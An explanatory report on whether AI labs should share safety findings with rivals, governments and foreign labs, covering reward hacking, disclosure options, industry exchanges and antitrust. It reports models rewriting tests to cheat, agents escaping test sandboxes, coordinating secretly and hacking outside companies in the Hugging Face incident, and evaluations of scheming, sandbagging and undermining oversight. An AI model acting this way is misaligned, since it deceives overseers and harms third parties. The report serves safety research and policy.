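# Sharing AI safety research with rival developers, governments and foreign labs

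## What developers have to share, and who could receive it

AI safety research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended, detect when they do not, and prevent people from misusing them. A *safety finding* is a result of that research. Many concern *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

Much AI safety research happens inside *frontier developers*, the companies, or labs, that train the most capable AI models. They compete with one another, and few outsiders can examine their newest models. When a lab learns something about making models safe, it can publish the finding, share it privately with chosen parties, or keep it secret. If it keeps the finding secret, other labs may release models with a fault that somebody already knew how to fix, but sharing it may help a competitor or a foreign state build a stronger model.

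In late 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts them with dozens of strong Chinese developers, including large technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. On the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 stood at 65 points in November and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at about six and a half months. The lag depends on the test. In an analysis that Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* described in June, Chinese models trailed by four to six months on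 tests with published questions and by eight to ten on tests with secret ones. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a performance gap of only about 3 percent, but the lag in time is more relevant here because time is what a lagging lab stands to gain from someone else's research. Most of the Chinese developers release their best models for anyone to download, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep theirs closed.

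### An invented finding

Labs train models partly by setting them tasks and rewarding attempts that pass an automatic check. A model can learn to pass the check without doing the task. For example, a model told to repair a program may instead rewrite the tests the program has to pass. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. Suppose an American developer discovers a change in training that makes its model cheat much less on such tasks. This example is hypothetical, but researchers have published similar findings.

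In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to cheat during training also showed a clear rise in misaligned behaviour more generally, while models that never learned to cheat did not. The experimenters then tried inoculation prompting, which adds a line to the training instructions presenting cheating as acceptable in that setting. Models trained this way had misalignment scores very close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used two small models from Alibaba. With an added line in their training prompts, both exploited a loophole in nearly every attempt. When the experimenters removed the line for testing, the cheating almost disappeared.

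A remedy of this kind can fit into one sentence, which makes it very easy to share, but it is also easy to get wrong. *Shallow Beliefs* tried to produce the same effect by training a model on synthetic documents until it consistently stated that cheating was compatible with good behaviour. The model kept to that position even in debate and under hostile prompting, but the documents did not give the protection that the added line gave.

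### What the developer could disclose

"Sharing safety research" can mean quite different things. The least the developer in the invented case could disclose is the general result that changing the training instructions reduced cheating. A competent recipient would learn that the problem has a solution and roughly where to look, but would still have to find the method. The failure of the synthetic documents suggests that a reasonable guess might not work.

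A detailed training recipe would add the exact wording, the tasks, the stage of training at which the change applies, and the variants that failed. A recipient could then reproduce the result without repeating the search. It would also learn something about how the developer trains models in general, which is one source of *capability leakage*, the help that a shared safety finding gives its recipient in building more capable models. The finding itself can be another source. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers and improves both safety and performance.

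Test results would show how often a model cheated before and after the change. They help a recipient decide how far to trust that model, but they don't fix its behavior. Some test results are also *dual-use*, meaning they can serve both protective and harmful or military purposes. Results on cheating in programming tasks carry little risk of misuse. Tests of whether a model can help make biological or nuclear weapons are riskier because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, they involve information that bears on national security.

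A developer can give different readers different versions of the same document. The safety framework of xAI, Elon Musk's company, is quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It allows the company to redact what it publishes to protect public safety, national security and intellectual property, and says the company can give the full text to vetted outside testers or government agencies. The evaluators scored xAI's commitment to sharing with peers and governments at only 25 percent, because the framework mostly describes what the company "may" do.

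An incident report describes a particular event, such as a faulty program going into service after a model rewrote a customer's tests. The recipient learns that the failure occurs outside the laboratory and can look for it in its own products. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes formal reporting to an authority after a defined event from the continuing exchange of knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. The distinction matters because labs will mention fewer near misses to their peers if doing so could create a legal duty to report them.

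Threat intelligence is information about attackers and their methods. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes a two-way exchange of it in the United States. Government agencies would supply profiles of hostile groups, undisclosed software flaws and alerts about operations in progress, and companies would supply incident reports, new attack methods and early signs of coordinated campaigns. This would help recipients defend their systems, but it wouldn't make a model cheat less. Sharing threat intelligence is easy to confuse with sharing alignment methods because both are called information sharing. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 AI industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked "information and incident sharing" second in importance. That item covers threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons, so its high rank is evidence of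 demand for those things but only weak evidence of demand for alignment methods.

Model access is permission to use or test a model. An evaluator with access could measure the cheating directly, without knowing how the developer had reduced it. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Even ordinary access carries the risk of *distillation*, which is training one model on the outputs of another, sometimes without permission. According to Tom's Hardware, many observers believe Chinese labs have made much of their progress this way, though several of the labs deny it.

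Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Releasing the improved model's weights would give everyone a model that cheats less, but it wouldn't show them how to make another. It would also let people undo the improvement. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers removed the safety training of downloadable models at very low cost. A developer cannot recall weights once they are public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarized by IISD, a sustainable-development institute, also describes misuse as harder to prevent and trace when the weights are open. A developer can still share its findings freely while restricting access to the weights.

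### Where the finding could go

A developer can share safety research with the public, a domestic rival, a government body or a foreign lab. Publication reaches all of them at once, while a private exchange reaches only the labs the developer picks. Sharing through an industry body reaches that body's members. One example is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. A government can receive a finding in confidence and then pass it on or withhold it.

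If the developer publishes the full method, independent researchers can test it on other models and may find faults, for instance that the model has only learned to cheat in ways the tests do not catch. Small developers get a remedy that they could not have afforded to look for. The developer loses control of the method, since its closest competitor can read the paper on the same day as everyone else. A malicious reader might also reverse the method to produce a model that cheats more, but this adds little danger because models readily learn to cheat without help. Publishing only the general result would protect more of the developer's training methods, but some readers would build a version that does not work and believe themselves protected.

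In a private exchange with a domestic rival, the developer could include the failed variants and the details of its training tasks, which it would be unlikely to publish. The rival's models would then cheat less too, and the rival might share its own research in return. But a model that repairs a program is a better product than one that fakes the repair, so the developer would be giving away something that customers pay for. It would also have to consider antitrust law, which prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain competition. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability.

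Some exchange between American rivals is already going on. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety, in discussions that followed a July proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an American standards body (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*). In 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would work toward sharing information about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) tries to check such promises, and it counts only what goes beyond public disclosure as sharing between companies. That is the right definition, but it is hard to tell from outside how much the companies share, because outsiders are least likely to see information that hasn't been made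 public.

The developer could instead take the finding to a government body that tests advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. Testers there could look for the same fault in other companies' models, ask those companies what they were doing about it, and compare the finding with classified information that no lab has. But a regulator might treat the disclosure as an admission of fault, or the agency might not pass the finding on. CAISSI has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story in La Nación from November 2026. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing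 agency officials to move to White House* carried a report that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISSI officials. A developer that told only CAISSI could not count on any other lab hearing of the remedy.

A foreign lab might learn of the finding from a published paper, from a direct exchange, or through academics. Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and that some of these papers are on AI safety, though most American safety research has no foreign co-author. The case for telling a Chinese lab is that people all over the world, including Americans, use Chinese models, so a remedy adopted in China also protects users elsewhere. There is some reason to expect the remedy to work on Chinese models, because the *Countdown-Code* experiments worked on Alibaba's, though only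 on small ones.

But Bucknall and colleagues set out four risks of cooperating with a geopolitical rival. The work may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, it may help the rival more than the sharing country, it may expose sensitive information about other strategic technology, and it may let a hostile partner do harm, for example by planting a hidden backdoor in shared software. The last two risks hardly arise with a written method for training models not to cheat, which includes no software and no secrets about power grids or weapons. The serious risk is that the rival gains more than the country that shares, because a lab some six months behind might make up part of the distance once its training no longer rewards faked successes. The developer might also need an export licence to share some technical material.

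Safety research is easier to share when the developer can say little and still be useful. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that this was possible because the early devices were simple enough to describe without compromising sensitive information about the weapons. One line added to a training prompt is about as easy to separate from the rest of a lab's knowledge, but a full recipe, with its task lists and failed variants, is much harder.

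People who have considered these trade-offs hold four views on who should receive safety findings. Some want every developer to receive them, including foreign ones, because an unsafe model can do harm far from where it was built. Others want rivals to share findings within a closed group, whose members can speak more freely than they could in print. Still others would keep findings from competitors and foreign labs altogether because they fear what the findings would reveal. And some want the government to receive the findings first and decide what goes abroad.

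## The view that safety findings should reach every developer

The case for open release starts from the fact that an AI accident can harm people who never dealt with the company responsible. An agent that escapes from a test may break into a stranger's servers, and a model that explains how to make a weapon endangers people even in countries where nobody uses the model. If a careless lab abroad can harm Americans, they are better off when that lab learns to be careful, whatever they think of its government.

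### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that five developers train advanced models, and that each has a hypothetical 2 percent chance of causing a severe accident in a given year. If the accidents are independent, meaning that one developer's accident does not change the chance of another's, the chance that all five get through the year safely is 0.98 to the fifth power, or about 90.4 percent. The chance of at least one accident is therefore about 9.6 percent.

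Now one developer finds a method that halves its own risk to 1 percent. If it keeps the method secret, the chance of an accident somewhere falls only to 8.7 percent, because the other four are as dangerous as before. If all five use the method, the chance falls to 4.9 percent. The developer achieves about a fifth of the possible reduction by acting alone.

It is a strong assumption that accidents at different developers are independent. Developers copy one another's training methods and buy tests from the same suppliers, so one flaw may affect them all. In the extreme case, a single event, such as the failure of software that all five rely on, causes accidents at every developer in one year out of fifty, and no other accidents occur. If the method protects the developers that use it in half of those bad years, and in the same half for each of them, the yearly chance of at least one accident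 stays at one in fifty until the last developer adopts the method.

| Developers using the method | Chance of at least one accident, independent causes | Chance of at least one accident, one shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 2% |
| 1 | 8.7% | 2% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 2% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 2% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 1% |

In both columns the benefit comes from developers adopting the method, which publication allows but does not ensure. The benefit also depends on which developers adopt it. Suppose instead that four careful developers carry a 1 percent risk each and a careless one carries 6 percent, making the chance of at least one accident 9.7 percent. That chance falls to 7.9 percent if the four careful developers halve their risks, and to 6.8 percent if only the careless one does. This is the best argument for including foreign labs, though carelessness is not confined to them. In July 2026 the Future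 of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave failing marks for safety to the American company xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

The calculations also leave out capability leakage. If publication brought the number of users to three but sped up everyone's work enough to raise the underlying risk from 2 percent to about 2.6 percent, the world would be no safer than if the inventor had not published.

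### Why a competitor would adopt the method

Anthropic's founders hoped to lower the risk from the whole industry's models as well as their own. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes three ways a company could do this through a "race to the top". Other companies could adopt the safety techniques it published. Its responsible practices would attract the best staff, which would push competitors to adopt similar practices. Its detailed risk analyses would help the public oversee the industry.

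When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some good practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, Amodei writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei also concedes that the race to the top works best for the leading company, but that a safety-minded company that takes the lead speeds up the field it is trying to make safer.

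This evidence is thin because it comes from the head of the company that does the recruiting and includes no count of practices that spread. There is also evidence against the claim. Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. The Future of Life Institute reported in July that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments as their models grew more powerful. Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had created a durable replacement. Anthropic ranked first in the institute's ranking with only a C+.

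Competition probably spreads some safety findings much better than others. Rivals will want a method that stops coding models from faking bug fixes. But if a method makes a model slower or more expensive and prevents only a rare disaster, customers won't notice it's missing until the disaster happens. So the findings that competitors adopt most readily are often those that also improve the product, and sharing these is most likely to help rivals build more capable models.

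Amodei does not specifically propose helping foreign labs. In the same essay, he insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he supports both export controls and coordination with China on safety. But labs in China can read a published technique as easily as labs in the US can. Chinese labs probably face less pressure to adopt it, because few engineers choose between jobs at Anthropic and DeepSeek.

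### Private capabilities and public alignment

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a proposal on the discussion forum LessWrong, applies the argument to governments. It is based on a forecast that states will take over development of the most powerful systems and do the work in secret. Under the proposal, states would withhold whatever makes their models powerful but publish their alignment methods, including the training code, the evaluations and the results of attempts to make the models misbehave.

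Suppose the United States finds a better way to detect deceptive answers. Under the proposal, it would publish the method, making its rivals safer while keeping its own lead in capability. If it classified the method instead, its rivals would keep using worse ones, and the danger that one of them loses control of a system would be as great as before. Publishing works even if the rivals publish nothing in return, which is an advantage over a treaty that both sides would have to sign and verify.

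The proposal's claim that publishing alignment methods brings no strategic disadvantage is overstated, since by the proposal's own account some methods also improve capability. The proposal places methods on a spectrum. Evaluations, monitoring systems and tools for examining a model's inner workings add little capability, so states can publish them in full. For methods that improve both safety and capability, states would remove the details that help capability, and where they could not, they would accept a small strategic disadvantage. This position is easier to defend than the claim of no disadvantage, but removing details also means that some readers will build versions that fail.

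A harder problem is that the developer an aligned system obeys may be a dictatorship. The proposal warns that AI could free dictators from their dependence on workers, informers and loyal soldiers. A regime that wanted this would value a method for making its AI reliably obedient. Sharing such a method would reduce the risk of the regime losing control of its AI, but it would also help the regime keep control of its people. Publication lets citizens of a democracy check their government's methods, but it does little for people who cannot question their government.

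The proposal includes legislation or similar oversight to compel security agencies to publish, on the assumption that they won't do so willingly. It also includes an independent body to judge what counts as an alignment method, and international inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A legislature can order its own country's agencies to publish without foreign cooperation, but the inspections would require that cooperation because the legislature cannot give orders to a rival country's agencies.

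### What other labs learned from the Hugging Face incident

An accident in July 2026 gives better evidence of what disclosure does. OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It ran them in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and tried to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into some of OpenAI's research systems, then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own tests on 20 July and disclosed the next day that its models were responsible (OpenAI, 2026).

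Anthropic began to check its own records two days later. It reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it stopped all such tests on the first day of the review and had identified three incidents by the second. The review eventually covered 141,006 test runs. Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. Irregular, an outside company that ran the tests, had left an internet connection open by mistake, so the models had not needed to break out. Anthropic had told the models in its instructions that they had no connection.

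Irregular also worked for other labs. According to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026), it notified all those concerned in late July and said in September that it had fixed the known problems weeks before. On 6 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had attacked an outside service during a test. Irregular described this as the same fault that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

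The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dates from April, but Anthropic did not discover any of them until an announcement by OpenAI, a competitor, prompted it to look. Knowing that a model had escaped from a test was enough to start the search, without a technical method, and the fault Anthropic found was different from OpenAI's. A disclosure that revealed very little led other companies to repair their tests within weeks.

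The example supports public disclosure only up to a point, since Irregular seems to have told some of the labs privately. Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Google contacted the companies and worked with Irregular to change the tests, but it confirmed the incidents publicly only in September, when The Wall Street Journal reported them. Google's reason, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, was that the intrusions had not harmed the companies. Private notice was enough to get the tests changed, but it would not have reached a lab that used another testing company with a similar weakness.

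Labs learned more about causes as the investigation went on. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI researchers revealed in early August that the models had used an internal message board to help one another. On 26 August OpenAI published a full technical report, and METR (an independent organisation that evaluates AI models) and Redwood Research (a non-profit that studies AI safety) published a separate one. Three investigators had worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board, mainly to cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason in the agents' recorded reasoning was to find out how the test's automatic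 scorer worked so that they could trick it.

These findings help other developers know what to watch for. The agents were cheating on a test, which is a familiar fault, but they had also found a way to cooperate when OpenAI had meant them to work separately. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. This suggests that developers should remove impossible tasks, or reward a model for reporting that it cannot finish. OpenAI had also run the tests without many of the protections it gives to customers. It later found that using ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current system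 for monitoring models' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

A competitor can use all of this without learning how OpenAI makes its models capable. OpenAI now requires that kind of monitoring whenever it trains or tests its stronger models with tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also warned that other companies' models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable as those in the incident, which is a reason to want the lessons to reach the Chinese labs that release their models openly.

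Other labs have also made some changes. Anthropic promised wider monitoring of its tests and stricter checks on the companies that run them. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. He gave the incident as one of two reasons for slowing AI development, and the same essay contained the promise to admit outside evaluators. It is harder to know whether other labs have copied OpenAI's changes in training, because companies seldom announce whose ideas they are using.

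The outside investigation's limits affect how far readers can rely on it. Under the agreement with OpenAI, it covered the agents' behaviour and reasoning, mostly from 7 to 13 July, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned remedies would. The investigators took no payment and received about 1,300 transcripts, which Greenblatt calls an excellent precedent. But the figures on the hundredfold drop and the earlier alarm are OpenAI's own. According to The Decoder, METR has since proposed that companies keep systematic records of such incidents and open the most serious to deeper investigation. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese labs describe similar cheating in their technical papers but reveal little about their internal safety tests. For now, therefore, most published lessons come from American companies.

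### Weapon locks, satellites and ciphers

The closest parallel to sharing AI safety research with a rival state is American help to the Soviet Union with permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) presents this as a precedent for making a competitor safer out of self-interest. But it warns that help with safety must not advance China's AI, and suggests that discussing risk management or incident reporting may be safer than discussing technical matters. The comparison is weakest here, because some alignment methods make a model more useful, while a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. The Soviet government also had good reason to want the locks, since it feared unauthorised launches as much as the Americans did, whereas a company that doubts its model is dangerous has less reason to adopt a costly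 safeguard.

From 1994 to 1999, American and Chinese nuclear laboratories worked together on protecting nuclear material from theft. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China had come late to the nuclear field and was eager to learn, while the United States led it. In 1997, American specialists taught a two-week workshop in Beijing on how to physically protect storage sites. The two sides then built a demonstration facility there. The Americans brought cameras, metal detectors, coded locks and a barcode system for tracking material, and the Chinese provided the building, the fencing and instruments for detecting nuclear material.

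Both governments kept weapon designs out of the exchange. Committees approved every topic in advance, and the American side checked visitors' backgrounds, limited where they could go and coached its own scientists on handling awkward questions. Even so, the programme ended in 1999 after a congressional report accused China of using such contacts to steal nuclear secrets. Critics have since discredited many of the report's main claims. The programme is a precedent for sharing useful information with a rival under supervision, but it offers less support for open release, because publication allows no background checks and no control over follow-up questions. Nuclear security was also easier to separate from weapons work than AI safety is from AI development, since measures such as fencing a uranium store do not improve a warhead.

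The satellite consortium INTELSAT, which began in 1964, shared much more. It gave member countries access to a worldwide communications network, and its engineers taught them in detail how to build and run the ground stations that receive the signals. By 1979 the Soviet Union, Cuba and Romania had stations. The United States held back the rockets and launch sites, because much of the equipment used to launch satellites can also launch missiles. Until 1983 all of INTELSAT's satellites went up from Florida. In 1972 the American defence secretary, Melvin Laird, also objected to selling ground station equipment to China because it would improve military communications.

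Like the LessWrong proposal, INTELSAT spread the useful technology and kept the dangerous technology at home. But ground stations and rockets are separate machines, while an alignment method is applied in the same training run that produces a model's capabilities. The United States also led in communications satellites by several years and could offer cheap telephone and television links to countries that accepted its terms. An American lab about six months ahead has less bargaining power. INTELSAT's training seminars also suggest that publishing safety research may not be enough. Station operators complained that they had to listen to lectures and could not ask about their own equipment, and as the stations grew more complex, the teaching had to become more of a conversation. Readers of an alignment paper may likewise be unable to ask about their own systems.

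Encryption is the best precedent for full publication. In 1997 the United States government invited cryptographers from any country to propose a new standard cipher. The designers published their proposals, specialists around the world tried to break them, and a Belgian design won and became the Advanced Encryption Standard. Businesses worldwide adopted it, partly because so many outsiders had examined it. Meanwhile, governments kept many of their own ciphers and code-breaking methods secret.

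The comparison with encryption fails because designers build ciphers to stay secure even when an enemy knows everything except the key, and most AI safety methods have no equivalent secret. If a developer publishes a test, the questions may end up in the training data of the models it is meant to examine, and someone who knows how a monitor works may find a way around it. Encryption also illustrates the risk of sabotage. The US National Security Agency promoted Dual EC, a random-number generator that became part of international standards and that cryptographers widely believe contained a backdoor. Outside researchers were able to point out the weakness in 2007 because the design was public. The risk of sabotage is greater when rivals write a standard together than when one lab publishes a method that others are free to test.

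### The cost to the developer that publishes

A developer that publishes a finding takes on work that its competitors do not. Its researchers have to write up the method, repeat experiments for outside readers and remove confidential details, which takes time they could have spent on their own models. In the invented example, the inventor's own risk is 1 percent whether or not it publishes. The further reduction in risk comes from its competitors, which can use the method without developing it. A company that considered only its own accidents would therefore have no reason to publish.

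Amodei replies that sharing research helps a company attract staff, which makes up for some of what it loses. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* makes the same point about countries, quoting Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy and former OpenAI board member. Toner expects that if the American government restricted publishing, a significant number of researchers would choose to work elsewhere. This is plausible because researchers build their careers on published work, but neither source measures the effect. A lab's recruits also help with all kinds of research, including work that makes models more powerful.

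Trust is a less certain benefit of disclosure. Anthropic publicly commended OpenAI for its report, and a company that describes its own failures gives outsiders some reason to believe it when it reports a success. But disclosing an accident also invites bad publicity, which a competitor avoids for as long as it stays silent, as Google did until September.

The work involved in sharing a finding depends a great deal on what the developer publishes. OpenAI published its first notice a day after it had connected its models to the break-in, and that was enough for Anthropic to start its review. The full account of the causes took another five weeks.

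## The view that rivals should share within a closed group

A developer that publishes a safety method usually leaves out whatever would help a competitor build a stronger model or help an attacker get around a safeguard. Another lab often needs those details to make the method work. Advocates of private exchange want developers to give the details to a few rivals that have agreed in advance how they may use them.

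In the invented case, the details would be the full training recipe, including the variants that failed. Private exchange has a clearer advantage when the finding is a weakness. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training, and the same jailbreak can work on several companies' models. A lab that publishes one gives it to attackers and defenders on the same day. If the lab tells only other developers, they can repair their models first.

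Sharing research privately also brings less bad publicity than publishing it. A comment on an online forum, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, suggests that a lab's lawyers and communications staff may let it send research on severe risks to other labs when they would not let it publish the same work. This is a guess, but it is consistent with Google saying nothing about its escaped model until a newspaper reported the escape.

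Confidentiality does less to protect a lab from competition, because the other members of a closed group are the companies best able to turn a finding into a better product. So a lab will probably share a jailbreak with them more readily than a training method that improves its model.

### How the Frontier Model Forum's exchange works

The main closed group is the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta have joined its four founders, and all six companies signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about the risks of their most advanced models. According to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the companies' experts and lawyers had spent about a year deciding what the agreement should cover.

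The agreement lets members share three kinds of information. The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways of corrupting training data. The second is threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model, along with signs that identify the attackers. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help make a biological weapon, attack computer systems or act on its own. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses for what a member receives, all of which must serve safety or security. They include testing models, improving safeguards, safety research and making synthetic training data to close known safety gaps.

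The threats category covers threat intelligence. The other two categories can include safety findings, but they cover problems rather than remedies. The invented developer could report that models cheat on programming tasks, since that is a weakness in how they work. The agreement less clearly covers the change in training that reduces the cheating, although a recipient could develop its own remedy from the report. The limits on use are also easier to apply to some findings than to others. A company can keep a list of jailbreaks within its security team, but once its engineers know a better way to train a model, they can hardly ignore it when they build the next product.

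Members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared lists of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols, according to its February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They have also used the exchange to write guidance on dual-use prompts, questions that a student and a weapon-maker might both ask, and to build sets of test questions on them. This guidance is a safety finding. The Forum reports that the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it doesn't count them or describe a specific fix. The full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell what happens to a member that takes information and contributes none.

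### The tests OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic went further than the Forum's exchange. Each ran its own internal safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models flattered users, tried to preserve themselves, reported wrongdoing on their own initiative or helped people do harm, and whether they could undermine safety tests and human oversight. Some of the models' usual safeguards were switched off for these tests so that the testers could see more of the models' own behaviour.

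Neither company's models appeared seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. The tests also covered scheming, in which a model deceives its overseers to pursue a hidden aim. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports average scheming rates below 25 percent across all the models. The highest and lowest rates both came from reasoning models, so reasoning at length did not by itself make a model more or less honest. Some models stated in their reasoning that they meant to deceive, while others deliberately did badly on a task to avoid a penalty.

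The rate of up to 25 percent comes from extreme situations that the testers designed to put the models under pressure, so it does not mean that a model deceives a quarter of its users. Comparisons between the two companies are also uneven, because each may have trained its models to avoid the faults it tests for. The results dated quickly too, because by the time they came out OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which it described as substantially better on flattery and false statements (OpenAI, 2025).

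The two companies gave each other access to their models and produced safety findings by testing them. The tests measured faults but did not provide remedies. The exercise was only partly closed, since anyone could read the results. The most important limit was that neither company tested the other's unreleased models, which could have provided a warning before the public used them. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies may have feared attention from regulators. They may equally have wanted to keep their next products secret.

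### Distillation in April, standards in September

In April 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI exchanged information about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. All three had disclosed large-scale attempts by Chinese labs to distil their models. When one company closes a suspicious account, the owner may just move to a competitor, so companies can catch more of these attempts by comparing what they see. Useful clues include where network traffic comes from, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). Hashing turns a prompt into a short code, so two companies can check whether they received the same prompt without showing each other the text.

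This was purely threat intelligence and would not help a recipient train a safer model. It was also limited. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told Congress that because of antitrust law, members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

The talks that OpenAI disclosed in September covered safety more broadly. Chris Lehane, its head of global policy, said they had been going on for several weeks and compared them to airlines' cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Their most concrete result so far is a plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which the three companies hope to launch by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that its model is FINRA, the private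 body that regulates American stockbrokers. The companies wanted the federal government to oversee the new body, but the White House told them to reach agreement within the industry first, and they now plan to go ahead alone.

The authority would set qualifications for auditors, write guidelines for reporting incidents and support outside organisations that test models before release, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. To agree on a standard test, the companies would have to share some safety findings about which tests work, but they would not have to reveal how they made their models pass. The working group has also debated whether the authority should test models itself, since some members think the Commerce Department's AI testing centre lacks the resources to do it thoroughly.

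Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so Google and Meta have not promised to send alerts like the one OpenAI sent after the Hugging Face incident, which prompted Anthropic to check its own tests.

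### What antitrust law prohibits

Labs often cite antitrust law as the reason they do not share more. The main American statute is the Sherman Act of 1890, whose first section prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A court applying it must decide whether the companies made an agreement, what kind of restraint the agreement imposes and, in most cases, whether its benefits to competition outweigh the harm.

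A company that decides on its own to delay a model has made no agreement, even if it acts under public pressure, but a promise to a competitor is different. OpenAI's charter, for example, commits it to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would have to settle the terms of the assistance with the other developer, and a court might treat the result as an agreement to restrict output.

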